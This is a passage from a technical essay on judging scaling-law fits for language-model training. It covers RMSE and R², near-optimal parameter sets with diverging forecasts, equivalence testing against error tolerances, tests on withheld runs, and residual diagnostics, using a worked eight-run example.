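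Average error is most useful for choosing between curves with the same number of parameters. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small language-model networks on random walks, which are sequences of random steps between connected points of a graph. They fitted the losses with a power law and an exponential decay, each with three parameters, including an added constant. The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times lower when they fitted loss against the amount of data, and 5 to 100 times lower, with one exception, when they fitted it against model size.

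This is good evidence that the power law describes the losses better than the exponential, but not that the power law is correct. In one set of experiments, the exponential's RMSE was only about 0.0003. Without the noise floor of those runs, we can't tell whether the exponential fits badly or is just the worse of two good fits. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that leaving out the constant, the same mistake as in the eight-run example, can make exponents too small by more than a factor of two.

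Barkeshli and colleagues then compared the Chinchilla formula with two more flexible methods. One was a small neural network trained to predict the loss from the number of parameters and tokens. The other was kernel regression, which predicts a loss from the measured losses of similar runs. Both had significantly lower errors than the formula, including on validation points. The validation errors matter more because a network with enough weights can reproduce its training points even if it has learned nothing general. The researchers recommend such methods over the formula.

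Their result suggests that the Chinchilla formula misses real structure in the losses, which is consistent with the interaction between model size and data that Ajroldi and colleagues saw in their residuals. Barkeshli and colleagues used their neural network to fill in losses between measured combinations of model size and data, and then fitted power laws to the best combinations. The network isn't a good substitute for the formula far beyond the largest run, where a developer most needs predictions, because nothing in its form constrains them there.

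In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) used average error only as a first step. They studied models trained on the same text several times, and extended the Chinchilla formula with a penalty for overfitting. Even a penalty with one extra parameter gave a lower Huber loss and a higher R² than earlier formulas. Since R² only measures how well a law explains the runs it was fitted to, they also trained the model that each law recommended.

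With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 floating-point operations of compute, the best choice under the Chinchilla formula was 700 million parameters and ten passes over the text. Under a version of the new law with four extra parameters, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The second model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.73, against 20.44 for the first, so in this case the curve with the lower average error also led to the better model.

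A lower RMSE need not mean a better forecast. Adding a squared term to the straight line through the eight runs lowers the RMSE from 0.052 to 0.005 and raises R² to 0.9995. Dividing by the degrees of freedom barely changes this, and the new curve would still score better than the line on criteria that penalize extra parameters, such as AIC and BIC. But the curve is a parabola that reaches its lowest point at x = 7.7, just beyond the last run, and after that it predicts that more compute makes the model worse.

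### A low error can come from worse data

Li and colleagues trained models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters and refitted their scaling law under many choices. In one comparison, they either tuned the learning rate for each combination of model size and data or used the same rate throughout. Of the options they tried, a fixed rate of 0.001 gave the lowest fitting error, even though that rate was best only for the largest models and many of the fitted points therefore came from badly tuned training runs.

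The range of the data can also determine the conclusion even when the fit looks fine. A law fitted only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter recommended fewer than 18 for budgets above 10^22 operations. One fitted only to runs with 22 or more recommended more than 22. The average error over the included runs cannot reveal this, because the runs that would have contradicted the law are missing.

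Two analysts who fit the same formula to the same data can also report different average errors because one search for the best parameters stopped too early. On the Chinchilla runs recovered by Besiroglu and colleagues, a search that began at the originally published parameters ended almost where it had started, while a search from 4,500 starting points found a lower penalty.

A published RMSE or R² is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't say whether the residuals are logarithmic, how many parameters it fitted and which runs it left out. Readers often cannot check these details. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 45 quantified a scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided analysis code. Most did not validate the law in any meaningful way.

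### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even if an analyst finds the parameter values with the lowest possible average error, many other values may fit almost as well, and the resulting curves may diverge widely beyond the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei make this objection in *Ambiguous Fits*. They call the problem the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman took from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

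They define the near-optimal set as all parameter values whose fitting penalty exceeds the minimum by no more than a chosen margin. Standard software returns one member of this set, and incidental settings such as starting points can determine which one. They propose reporting the whole range of the set's predictions, because ranking by average error hardly distinguishes between its members.

Trying many parameter values cannot establish that range, because it may miss some good fits. Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound, a technique that rules out whole regions of parameter values at once. They rewrite the scaling law so that raising any parameter never lowers the predicted loss at any measured point. Within a box of parameter values, the lowest predictions then come from the corner where every parameter is smallest, and the highest from the opposite corner. If a measured loss is not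 between the lowest and highest predictions for that point, every curve in the box misses it by at least its distance from the nearer one.

For the eight runs, one box contains the curves L = E + C·r^x in which E and C are at least 1.8 and r is at least 0.7. The lowest prediction in the box for the last run is 1.8 + 1.8·0.7^7 = 1.948, but the measured loss is 1.878, so every curve in the box overpredicts that loss by at least 3.7%. If the program has already found a curve whose total penalty is smaller than the penalty for this one miss, it can discard the whole box.

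If the program cannot discard a box, it halves the box and repeats the calculation. It stops when the best curve found so far is provably within the chosen margin of the minimum. To find the highest prediction at a larger scale, it examines the boxes with the highest possible predictions first and discards those that cannot contain a near-optimal fit. To find the lowest prediction, it runs the same search but starts with the boxes with the lowest possible predictions.

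### The artificial case

Mlodozeniec and Frei tested the method on ten artificial losses spread over compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 operations, with 2% noise. The true curve was a power law whose exponent changed from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10^18 operations. They designed it so that several different laws would fit about equally well. They fitted the usual three-parameter law, a single power law plus an irreducible loss, to these data.

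This produced the two fits whose compute estimates differed by a factor of 74.6, although their penalties differed by less than 0.12%. Branch and bound showed that every fit within 1% of the minimum penalty predicts a loss between 0.12 and 0.24 at 3 × 10^23 operations, 300 times the largest budget in the data. Each guaranteed bound took less than a minute to compute for this three-parameter law.

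The guarantee applies only to the fits, not to the true curve. The formula that generated the data gives a loss of about 0.045 at that budget, far below the entire range. The true curve has no irreducible loss, but the fitted law needs a nonzero one to approximate the change of exponent, and this constant then stops the predicted loss from falling.

An analyst who knew the noise level would have rejected all these near-optimal fits instead of choosing between them. Even the smallest penalty, 0.0000592, corresponds to an average absolute residual of about 6%, three times the standard deviation of the noise. The artificial case therefore shows clearly that fits with similar penalties can give very different forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that this still happens after the analyst has ruled out curves of the wrong shape.

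RMSE can fail to distinguish the two curves when the noise is large. The parabola fitted to the eight runs misses them by about 0.5%, so the misfit is detectable with a noise floor of 0.1%. With 3% noise, the parabola's expected RMSE would be only about 2% higher than that of the true formula, and random variation could easily reverse their order, even though the true formula keeps falling and the parabola turns upwards.

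### The four real data sets

Mlodozeniec and Frei also fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla formula to four real series of training runs: 123 runs behind Chinchilla, 133 behind Meta's Llama 3, 81 from the open Delphi project and 149 from Apple. For each series, they looked for other parameters with a penalty no higher than the standard search reached from 3,125 starting points. From these, they chose the two sets that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute. The two sets' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series.

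These series have far more than eight points, so the problem is not confined to very small samples. But unlike the ranges in the artificial case, these ranges are not guaranteed. They come from a local search from a limited number of starting points, which may miss more extreme fits, so the true ranges for the thresholds used are at least as wide as those found. Certifying the ranges for five parameters at such small margins would have taken more computation than was available.

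But some of the thresholds were loose. The standard fits had penalties between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so the ranges include some fits that are not within 1% of the best. For comparison, with 123 runs, squared errors and independent normal noise, a 95% confidence region for five parameters would include fits up to about 10% above the minimum, so a fit 180% above it would be far outside. Dependence between the runs would make the region larger, but nobody can tell by how much from these data.

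Each run also used only one seed, and the analysis doesn't model the noise, as Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge, so their ranges have no stated probability of containing the true loss. The factors of 14 to 146 are best read as the disagreement that the standard procedure leaves unresolved, and a more thorough search could remove part of it.

### What remains stable, and what better data can add

Some conclusions change little when the inputs change. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper could be interpreted in three ways, which differed by up to 15.2% for a single model. When they refitted the law with each interpretation, the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter and declined only slightly, by 0.6 to 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute.

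Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by a constant changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters but left it steady across compute budgets. Adding a constant to every count had a more serious effect. As the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, the fitted exponent for model size rose from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to change with compute. Errors that grew or shrank systematically with model size also changed how the ratio varied with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues still conclude that the main Chinchilla results withstand sizeable errors.

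This reply narrows the conclusions of *Ambiguous Fits* but doesn't refute them. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the inputs and found one best fit each time, whereas Mlodozeniec and Frei kept the inputs fixed and compared many good fits. They also looked at different results. The best ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't depend on the irreducible loss E, but the predicted loss of a large model depends on it heavily. A developer may therefore know fairly well how to divide a budget between model size and data, but be very unsure what loss will result. The ratio isn't always reliable either, as the error in the original Chinchilla parameters showed.

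A more constructive answer is to choose training runs that will separate the competing fits. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, developed a method that chooses them one at a time. After each run, it refits the law from 64 starting points and keeps the distinct plausible fits. For each remaining run, it estimates how much the result would reduce those fits' uncertainty and disagreement at the large scales of interest. It then divides this estimate by a measure of the run's cost and picks the run with the highest score.

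They tested the method on 65 scaling laws from eight kinds of problem, using R² on large-scale runs kept out of the fit. R² is a harder test on these runs than on the fitted ones, and it is negative if the law predicts them worse than their average would. The method was often nearly as accurate as a fit to all the available runs, while using runs that made up about 10% of the total training cost.

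The experiment used the full data set as its standard of comparison, so it doesn't show that the full set would settle every ambiguity. The method also starts with the cheapest runs, 2.5 for each parameter of the law, so the Chinchilla formula needs about a dozen before any run is chosen deliberately. This suits a laboratory that can still decide what to train, but not an evaluator who is fitting a trend to eight released AI models and can't have a more informative ninth one trained.

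### Biased answers from clean data

More runs don't help if the fitting method converges on the wrong value. A popular way to find the best model size is to train models of several sizes with the same compute, plot loss against the logarithm of size, and fit a parabola. The parabola's lowest point is the estimate of the best size for that budget. Repeating this for several budgets gives a power law relating the best size to compute.

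Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied this method to noise-free losses calculated from the Chinchilla formula. It recovered the exponents exactly but placed the power law at the wrong height. A parabola is symmetrical, but the true curve of loss against size is steeper on one side unless the exponents α and β are equal. The parabola's lowest point is therefore off by the same factor at every budget.

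A parabola can have a small average error over the whole curve and still put its lowest point in the wrong place. The intercept of the power law was off by 0.3% when model sizes ranged from half to twice the best one, but by 4.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best one. The larger error makes the recommended number of tokens about 5% too low. Yet at a budget of 10^19 operations, the parabola fitted to the wider range has an RMSE of only about 0.006, or 0.2% of the loss.

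Czech and colleagues also applied the method to the Llama 3 runs, which they had read off a published figure. At the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model, the method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the Chinchilla formula did. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% confidence interval: $412,000 to $2.9 million).

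The asymmetry of the curve explains little of this. In a simulation with the fitted Llama 3 parameters and poorly centred model sizes, the method wasted only 0.2%. Most of the loss with the real data came from the experimental design, and the loss nearly disappeared when Czech and colleagues removed budgets whose runs were off-centre or whose curves were almost flat. The estimate of waste also assumes that the direct fit is correct, but Mlodozeniec and Frei found that such a fit is compatible with very different forecasts for four data sets, including the Llama 3 runs.

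## Error tolerances and predictions of withheld runs

Czech and colleagues measured a fitting error by the compute it would waste. A developer can also decide how large an error is acceptable. If a training run is worth its cost at any loss below 2.00 and the scaling law predicts 1.95, an error of 0.03 would not change the decision to train, even if a significance test would detect it. The analyst has to set this tolerance before fitting the law, because almost any curve can pass if the analyst chooses it after seeing the errors.

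Whether a fit passes also depends on which points the analyst tests. In the eight-run example, the straight line misses the measured losses by at most about 9%, so it passes a 10% tolerance at every run. It fails at x = 8, ten times the compute of the largest run, where its prediction is 13% too low. At x = 10, a thousand times the compute of the largest run, it predicts a loss of 1.31, which is about 26% below the true loss of 1.76 and also below the irreducible loss of 1.7.

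The analyst could have discovered this without training a ninth model. A line fitted to the first six runs is within about 4.5% of each of them, but its predictions for the two withheld runs are 10.1% and 17% too low, both outside the tolerance.

This check works because the withheld runs, like the forecast, lie beyond the fitted runs. If the analyst instead withholds any single run between x = 1 and x = 6 and refits the line to the other seven, the refitted line predicts the missing loss to within about 7%. Cross-validation, which withholds each run or group of runs in turn, consists largely of such easy tests.

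A fit that predicts withheld runs within tolerance at one distance may not do so at a greater one. A parabola fitted to the first six runs predicts the next two losses 1.4% and 4.0% too high, well within the tolerance, but the parabola fitted to all eight runs is 13% too high at x = 10. The increase from 1.4% to 4.0% already suggested that the error would grow with distance, so the sizes of the errors are useful as well as the pass or fail result.

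Withholding the largest runs also removes the data most informative about still larger ones. Without the last two runs, the line's prediction at x = 10 is 38% too low instead of 26%. Analysts can refit the law to all the runs after the test, but they are then using a slightly different law from the one they tested.

### Putting the burden of proof on the law

Noisy measurements make a significance test less likely to reject a bad law, because the analyst rejects a law only if its error is too large for noise to explain. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the error is at least as large as the margin, and the analyst accepts the law only if the data rule this out.

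The usual version is the two one-sided tests procedure, which the statistician Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing drug formulations. Let d be the measured error of the prediction on a logarithmic scale, s the standard error of d, and m the margin. The analyst tests two hypotheses:

- The true error is m or more. The analyst rejects this if (m − d)/s is above 1.645.
- The true error is −m or less. The analyst rejects this if (m + d)/s is above 1.645.

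The value 1.645 cuts off the top 5% of a normal distribution. If the analyst estimates s from a few residuals, the threshold is higher, for example 1.94 with six degrees of freedom. The law passes only if the analyst rejects both hypotheses, so running two tests doesn't raise the error rate. A law whose true error is outside the margin still passes at most 5% of the time. The procedure is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the error lies within the margin.

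Suppose the margin is 4% and the law misses a withheld run by 1%. If the standard error is 2%, an ordinary test finds no significant error, but the 90% interval runs from −2.3% to 4.3%, so the law fails the equivalence test. If the standard error is 0.5%, the ordinary test finds a significant error, with a p-value of 0.046. The law now passes the equivalence test, because the interval runs from 0.2% to 1.8% and an error that small doesn't matter for this decision.

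The standard error must include both the noise in the withheld run and the uncertainty of the fitted curve. For a straight line through eight runs and a withheld run at x = 10, it is about 1.46 times the noise of a single run. With 5% noise, the 90% interval extends 12% either way, so even an exact prediction would fail a 10% tolerance. The problem is worse for capability trends. If the withheld result were a time horizon as uncertain as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the test couldn't show that a trend is accurate to better than a factor of about 1.8, even if the trend predicted the measured value exactly.

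The line's own confidence interval can't replace a withheld run, because the calculation assumes that a straight line is the right shape. With a noise floor of 0.001, the 90% interval at x = 10 extends only about 0.2% either side of 1.31, but it is completely wrong because that assumption is false.

If there are several withheld runs, the analyst should compare each run's error with the tolerance. Errors of +8% and −8% average to zero, but neither prediction is accurate enough for a developer who needs errors within 4%.

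### How wide the margin should be

The margin of error allowed for a prediction should be no smaller than the noise floor, because a prediction cannot be confirmed more precisely than repeated runs agree with each other. It should also be no larger than the differences that developers act on. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* uses both limits. It cites seed noise of up to 3.5%, and its survey of published comparisons found no widely adopted modelling change that was justified by a difference of less than 4%. It concludes that an error of about 4% is the best to expect or demand of a scaling law, and that a law with errors of up to 20% can still distinguish between many choices.

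Some of the differences in the survey were much larger than 4%. Two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained before and after its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code, differed in loss by 40%. Doubling the training text of a 400-million-parameter model lowered the loss by about 4%, and removing duplicate text from Pythia's training data lowered it by about 5%. A scaling law with a 20% error could help with the comparison that showed a 40% difference, but not with the other two.

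Even a 4% error tolerance is too loose for many decisions. Ajroldi and colleagues measured seed noise of only about 0.1% of the loss, so developers can detect much smaller differences in some settings. For a model of Chinchilla's size, 4% of the loss that Besiroglu and colleagues' law predicts is 0.079. This is slightly more than the whole contribution of finite data, so a law could omit the finite-data term and still pass.

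A small error in predicted loss can mean a large error in estimated compute. In the eight-run example, the true loss at x = 10 is 1.763, and more compute can remove at most 0.063 of it. Lowering the loss by 1% would take almost nine times the compute. A developer who needs to know the compute for a target loss to within a factor of two therefore needs a loss prediction accurate to about 0.35%.

The acceptable error depends on the decision. When a developer chooses between two training recipes, larger errors could reverse their order, but the order is safe if each prediction is off by less than half the difference between the predicted losses. This margin can be stricter than necessary, because much of the error cancels in the comparison if both scaling laws err in the same direction. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* lists ignoring the direction of errors as a limitation of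 its own error measure.

When deciding whether to train a single model, a developer can set the error tolerance to the gap between the predicted loss and the highest acceptable loss. Only an overoptimistic prediction leads to a wasted run, so the tolerances for predictions that are too low and too high need not be equal. In the example, suppose the run at x = 10 is worthwhile only if its loss is below 1.5. No budget could achieve a loss of 1.5, even though the line's prediction of 1.31 seems to leave plenty of room.

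### Separating misfit from noise

When both noise and misfit contribute to the residuals, an analyst can estimate the noise from repeated measurements and subtract it before applying the tolerance. Yan, Xu and Yao (2026) developed such a procedure for physics and biology in *Equal-response probing with replicate calibration identifies scaling relations from noisy observations*. They test whether a quantity with two inputs, such as the friction in a rough pipe, depends only on a single combination of them. If it does, the measurements all fall on one curve when plotted against that combination.

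They fit a curve to 40 points, each the average of six repeats, and divide the typical residual by the standard deviation of the 40 averages. This ratio is the observed departure from a single curve. The scatter among the repeats gives the part of the ratio that noise alone would cause. On average, squared misfit and squared noise add up, so

remaining departure = √(observed departure² − noise²)

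and they set the result to zero if the noise is the larger of the two. In a model of wound healing with slow cell migration, the observed departure was 1.42% and the noise 0.77%, which leaves 1.19%. This is within their tolerance of 5%, so a single combination of inputs is good enough. For pipe flow at medium speeds, the remaining departure was 14.9%, and the simplification failed.

The procedure has a third verdict, "unresolved", for when the noise is at least as large as the tolerance and the remaining departure doesn't exceed the noise. A fit therefore can't pass merely because noise hides the misfit.

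Yan and colleagues tested the 5% tolerance on 1,000 artificial cases with known departures. At the ordinary noise level, the procedure wrongly passed 1 of the 309 cases with a departure above 5% and wrongly failed 34 of the other 691. With four times the noise, it wrongly passed 12, wrongly failed 25 and left eight unresolved. Most of the mistakes were on cases with departures close to 5%. The procedure passes a case when the estimated departure is within the tolerance, whereas an equivalence test also requires a confidence interval to fit within it.

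They measured the effect of changing the tolerance of a separate part of the procedure, which checks whether the quantity responds to the inputs in the same direction throughout the range. This tolerance is an angle, and they tried several angles on the same 1,200 artificial cases at each noise level.

| Noise | Tolerance | Unresolved | Acceptable cases failed | Unacceptable cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
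| Ordinary | 0.5° | 55.4% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary | 4° | 5.5% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary | 8° | 0.25% | 1.2% | 9.2% |
| Four times | 0.5° | 84.9% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Four times | 4° | 48.2% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Four times | 8° | 22.3% | 1.0% | 9.2% |

A wider tolerance produces more verdicts but also passes more cases that should fail. Part of the rise in wrong passes at 8° comes from the choice of cases, because many of the departures above 8° exceeded it only slightly. At a tolerance of 4°, extra noise mostly made verdicts "unresolved" rather than wrong.

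The measurements came from formulas and simulations rather than AI training runs, and Yan and colleagues added independent noise to them. They excluded correlated errors, and each application used 3,840 evaluations. A laboratory that trains eight models with one seed each cannot copy the procedure, but it can use the noise subtraction if it has repeated a few of its cheaper runs.

Their 5% tolerance is also stricter than it sounds, because it is relative to the spread of the results. In the eight-run example, the straight line's corrected RMSE of 0.060 is about 6% of the loss, but it is 25% of the standard deviation of ln L across the eight runs, which is 0.240. The line is therefore within a 10% tolerance on the loss but far outside a 5% tolerance on the spread.

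### How well scaling laws predict withheld models

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* has the broadest test of accuracy on withheld models, covering 485 models in more than 40 families. For each family, it fits the Chinchilla formula without the models with the most parameters, then predicts those models' losses over the last 70% of training. It averages the absolute errors as a percentage of the measured loss. The best typical error is about 4%.

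A naive forecast that the largest model will do no better than the best smaller one would be off by 18% on average, and almost never by less than 5%. An error of 4% is therefore a good result, but the naive forecast would often meet a 20% tolerance. In the eight-run example, it is only 6.5% too high at x = 10, so it meets the 10% tolerance and beats both the line and the parabola. An analyst should therefore require a law to beat the naive forecast as well as meet the tolerance.

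Prediction accuracy varied widely between model families. The four smallest models were enough to keep the error below 10% for the GPT, Gopher and OPT families. The smallest Pythia models were not enough, and a single outlier could make the Pythia predictions inaccurate. Cross-validation on the fitted models failed to identify such outliers. Adding more models reduced their effect, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* recommends using at least five, which can be small.

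The error also depended on how much larger the target model was than the models used to predict it. When the analysis borrowed the parameters for model size from another family's law, the error for the 175-billion-parameter OPT model was 37% using models of up to 8.7 billion parameters, 25% using models of up to 13 billion, and 15% using models of up to 30 billion. But for OLMo, another family, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%.

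The tests also support the guide's advice to use checkpoints, since laws fitted only to the ends of training curves predicted withheld models worse. Discarding the first 10 billion tokens of training also helped, reducing the error for some models, including OPT and Pythia, from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. Neighbouring checkpoints have correlated errors, but the comparison is still valid because it measures directly, on a withheld model, whether including them improved the prediction. However, several checkpoints of one withheld model amount to little more than one test.

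Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested much smaller models. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make decisions about the method, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. The final test needed separate models because a withheld run is no longer an independent test once it has guided the choice of method. For instance, the researchers dropped the two shortest training budgets from the fit after seeing that this improved the predictions at 67 and 134 million.

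With thorough tuning, the law's root-mean-square error for the 268-million-parameter models was about 0.0045 bits per character, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how the text is divided into tokens. These models had eight times the parameters of the largest models used to fit the law and used about 64 times the compute.

That accuracy depended on trying many configurations (combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size). With 4 configurations per model size, no law was visible, and with 16, Lourie and colleagues could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but predicted poorly. Its predictions were accurate only with 256. Small models are especially hard to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A prediction may therefore fail because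 the runs were badly tuned, even if the formula is right.

Even well-tuned laws became unreliable farther from the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to independent samples of 128 runs per model size. The laws made similar predictions near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss, which dominates the prediction for very large models.

This mattered when they compared two language model designs, which place the normalization layer either before or after each processing step. They fitted laws to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and withheld those of 134 million. The laws predicted that the "after" design would do better at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own irreducible loss, but that the "before" design would stay ahead if both shared one value. The two assumptions predicted the withheld models about equally well, so the test could not settle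 which long-range forecast was more credible. They preferred the "before" design because it was better at the sizes they had measured and easier to tune.

A good prediction of loss also doesn't guarantee a good prediction of benchmark scores. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier paper from 2025, also led by Lourie, in which as few as 39% of downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions, scaled reliably. A developer who cares about a particular ability therefore needs to withhold results on it.

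### How an error in one run reaches the forecast

For a straight line, it is possible to calculate exactly how much each run contributes to a forecast. Lourie and colleagues use the standard result for least squares. Let the K fitted runs be at positions x_j, with average x̄, and let y_j be the logarithm of each loss. Write S for the sum of the squared distances (x_j − x̄)². The fitted slope is

slope = Σ(x_j − x̄)y_j / S

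The line passes through the average point (x̄, ȳ), so its prediction at a new position x* is ȳ + slope·(x* − x̄). Substituting the slope turns the prediction into a weighted sum of the measured values, Σw_j·y_j, with weights

w_j = 1/K + (x* − x̄)(x_j − x̄)/S

The first term is the run's share in the average. The second is its influence on the slope, multiplied by the distance of the forecast. In the example, K = 8, x̄ = 3.5 and S = 42, so for a forecast at x* = 10 the weights are:

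| Run x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.42 | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

About two thirds of an error in the last run's measured loss carries over to the forecast, so if that loss is 3% too high, the predicted loss at x = 10 is about 2% too high. An error in the run at x = 3 has almost no effect. Errors in the smallest runs shift the forecast in the opposite direction, because raising the left end of the line lowers the right end. If poor tuning makes the smallest model's loss 5% too high, the forecast becomes about 2% too low, which makes the large model look better than it will be.

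Each run affects the forecast more when there are fewer runs. In a forecast one step beyond the data, the last run has a weight of 0.5 if there are eight runs and 1 if there are only four, so with four runs its entire error carries into the forecast.

If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, they partly cancel, and the forecast at x = 10 has a standard error of 1.06σ. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, they cancel less, and the standard error rises to about 1.41σ.

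Lourie and colleagues use the weights to decide how much to tune each model size. They assume that the remaining tuning error after M random configurations shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of settings that effectively matter. If reaching a given error takes 100 configurations with two such settings, it takes about 14 with one and about 860 with three. The best plan is to try more configurations where runs take little compute and where their weight in the forecast is large. They have not yet run an experiment designed this way, and the calculation ignores seed noise.

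The weights are exact only for a straight line. A law with an unknown irreducible loss can behave similarly, but its forecast is not a fixed weighted sum of the results. The weights also cover only measurement error, whereas the line's 26% miss in the example comes entirely from its shape.

### How many successful predictions are enough

Withheld runs at the largest scales are expensive, so a developer seldom has more than a few. Suppose a law predicts three withheld runs and all three fall within the tolerance. If the true success rate were p, this would happen with probability p³, which is below 5% when p is less than about 0.37. At 95% confidence, three successes therefore show only that the success rate is above about 37%. Supporting a rate above 90% would take 29 successes without a failure.

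The calculation also assumes that the three tests are independent, but predictions from one fitted law share every error in that law, and the withheld models may share training data and code. If the three tests always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one test, and a single success shows only that the success rate is above 5%.

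## Visual checks of the residuals

A plot of the residuals can show where a curve fails and in which direction, and it often suggests a better curve. A miss on a withheld run shows that the curve is wrong but not why. No single number can replace the plot, because an RMSE of 5% may come from a smooth bend in the data that the curve doesn't follow, from one failed training run or from ordinary noise, and each needs a different remedy.

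In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets with nearly the same means, variances and correlations. Straight lines fitted to them have almost the same slope, RMSE and R², but the graphs look very different. The first shows points scattered around a line, and the second shows a smooth curve. In the third, all but one of the points lie on a line, and in the fourth, a single point determines the slope. Gosiewska and Biecek cite the four sets as a reason to supplement numerical measures with plots.

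### Which plots to draw, and how to read them

The most common plot shows the residuals against the fitted values, with a horizontal line at zero. If the curve is right and the errors are independent, the points scatter around the line without a pattern. Plotting the residuals against the measured values is worse, because each measured value contains the same noise as its residual, so the two correlate even when the curve is right. For a straight line fitted by least squares, that correlation is √(1 − R²), or 0.23 in the eight-run example.

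The analyst should also plot the residuals against each input. The eight runs have only one input, compute, so this plot is a mirror image of the first. The Chinchilla formula has two inputs, and a plot against one can hide a problem with the other. For instance, the opposite trends that Ajroldi and colleagues found for small and large models would partly cancel on a plot against data alone. The analyst therefore has to colour the points by model size or draw a separate panel for each size.

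Another useful plot shows the residuals in order of scale, date or measurement, even if the formula doesn't use that order. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) do this in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* for a regression of Boston house prices, looking for signs of a lurking variable, one that affects the results but is missing from the model. In a capability trend, that variable might be the developer or the version of the task suite. A plot of each residual against the next one should show no pattern if the errors are independent.

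Residuals show curvature when they have one sign in the middle of the range and the other at both ends. The fitted curve then bends too little or too much, and its forecasts are likely to err in the same direction as the last few residuals.

The residuals of a least-squares line cannot drift (rise or fall steadily) against the line's own input, because the fit removes any linear trend. They can still drift against a variable that the formula leaves out, or in withheld runs beyond the fitted range.

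Residuals fan out when their spread widens towards one end of the plot. The curve may still have the right shape, but a fit that weights all points equally gives the noisy ones too much influence, and the usual standard errors are wrong. In scaling laws, poorly tuned small models are a likely cause. Gosiewska and Biecek's software can plot the square root of each standardized residual's absolute value against the fitted value, so that fanning appears as a slope.

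Clustering means that related points have similar residuals, for instance when every model from one developer lies above the trend. The residuals in a cluster probably share a cause, which makes the effective sample size smaller than the number of points.

### The eight runs

The residuals of the straight line form a U, falling from +0.084 at x = 0 to −0.059 at x = 3 and rising back to +0.073 at x = 7. The runs test, which uses only their signs (+ + − − − − + +), did not reject the line. On the plot, the analyst can also see how smoothly the residuals change from one point to the next.

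The analyst can also use the plot to roughly estimate the next error. The last three steps between residuals are +0.026, +0.043 and +0.057. If the next step were only as large as the last, the residual at x = 8 would be 0.130. The actual residual is 0.140, so the analyst could have predicted most of the line's error there without a ninth run.

Plotting each residual against the next gives seven points, five of which pair residuals of the same sign. The points follow a smooth arc, whereas noise that carries over from run to run would scatter them around a sloping line. If the runs were noisy, the two patterns would be hard to tell apart. A plot of the autocorrelation function, which shows the correlation between residuals one or more steps apart, is less useful here because the correlation between neighbours is only 0.38, within the approximate 95% limits of ±0.69 for eight points.

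Adding a squared term removes the U. The residuals of the resulting parabola, in thousandths, are +6, −4, −6, −3, +2, +6, +5 and −6. They form an S and are mostly several times the noise floor of 0.001, so the parabola also has the wrong shape. The last run lies below the parabola because the curve is already flattening before it turns upward.

### Why a straight log-log plot is weaker evidence

Many papers support a scaling law with a graph of loss against compute on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line. The vertical axis must cover the whole fall in loss, so the residuals take up very little of it. On a graph 10 cm tall with an axis from 1 to 10, the straight line misses the middle of the eight runs by at most 2.6 mm. The parabola's largest miss is about 0.25 mm, which is less than the width of a typical plotted point. The vertical axis of a residual plot covers only the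 range of the residuals, so the same misses fill the height of the graph.

The graph is an even weaker check if the analyst first subtracts an irreducible loss chosen to make the points look straight. Subtracting 1.6 from the eight losses instead of the true 1.7 gives a nearly straight plot with an R² of 0.997, but the fitted exponent is 0.126 instead of 0.15, and the residuals still form a U.

### A new term for models trained on faulty hardware

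McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, changed their scaling law after seeing curved residuals. They trained language models of 7.9 million to 930 million parameters on simulated faulty hardware, which randomly dropped small blocks of the models' calculations, and fitted the data from each of 17 fault rates separately. They averaged the residuals from the Chinchilla formula over token budgets and repeated runs, then plotted them against model size. The residuals were clearly curved at every fault rate above zero.

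In the Chinchilla formula, the logarithm of the model-size term falls in a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. McCourt and colleagues allowed it to bend:

ln(model-size term) = α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²

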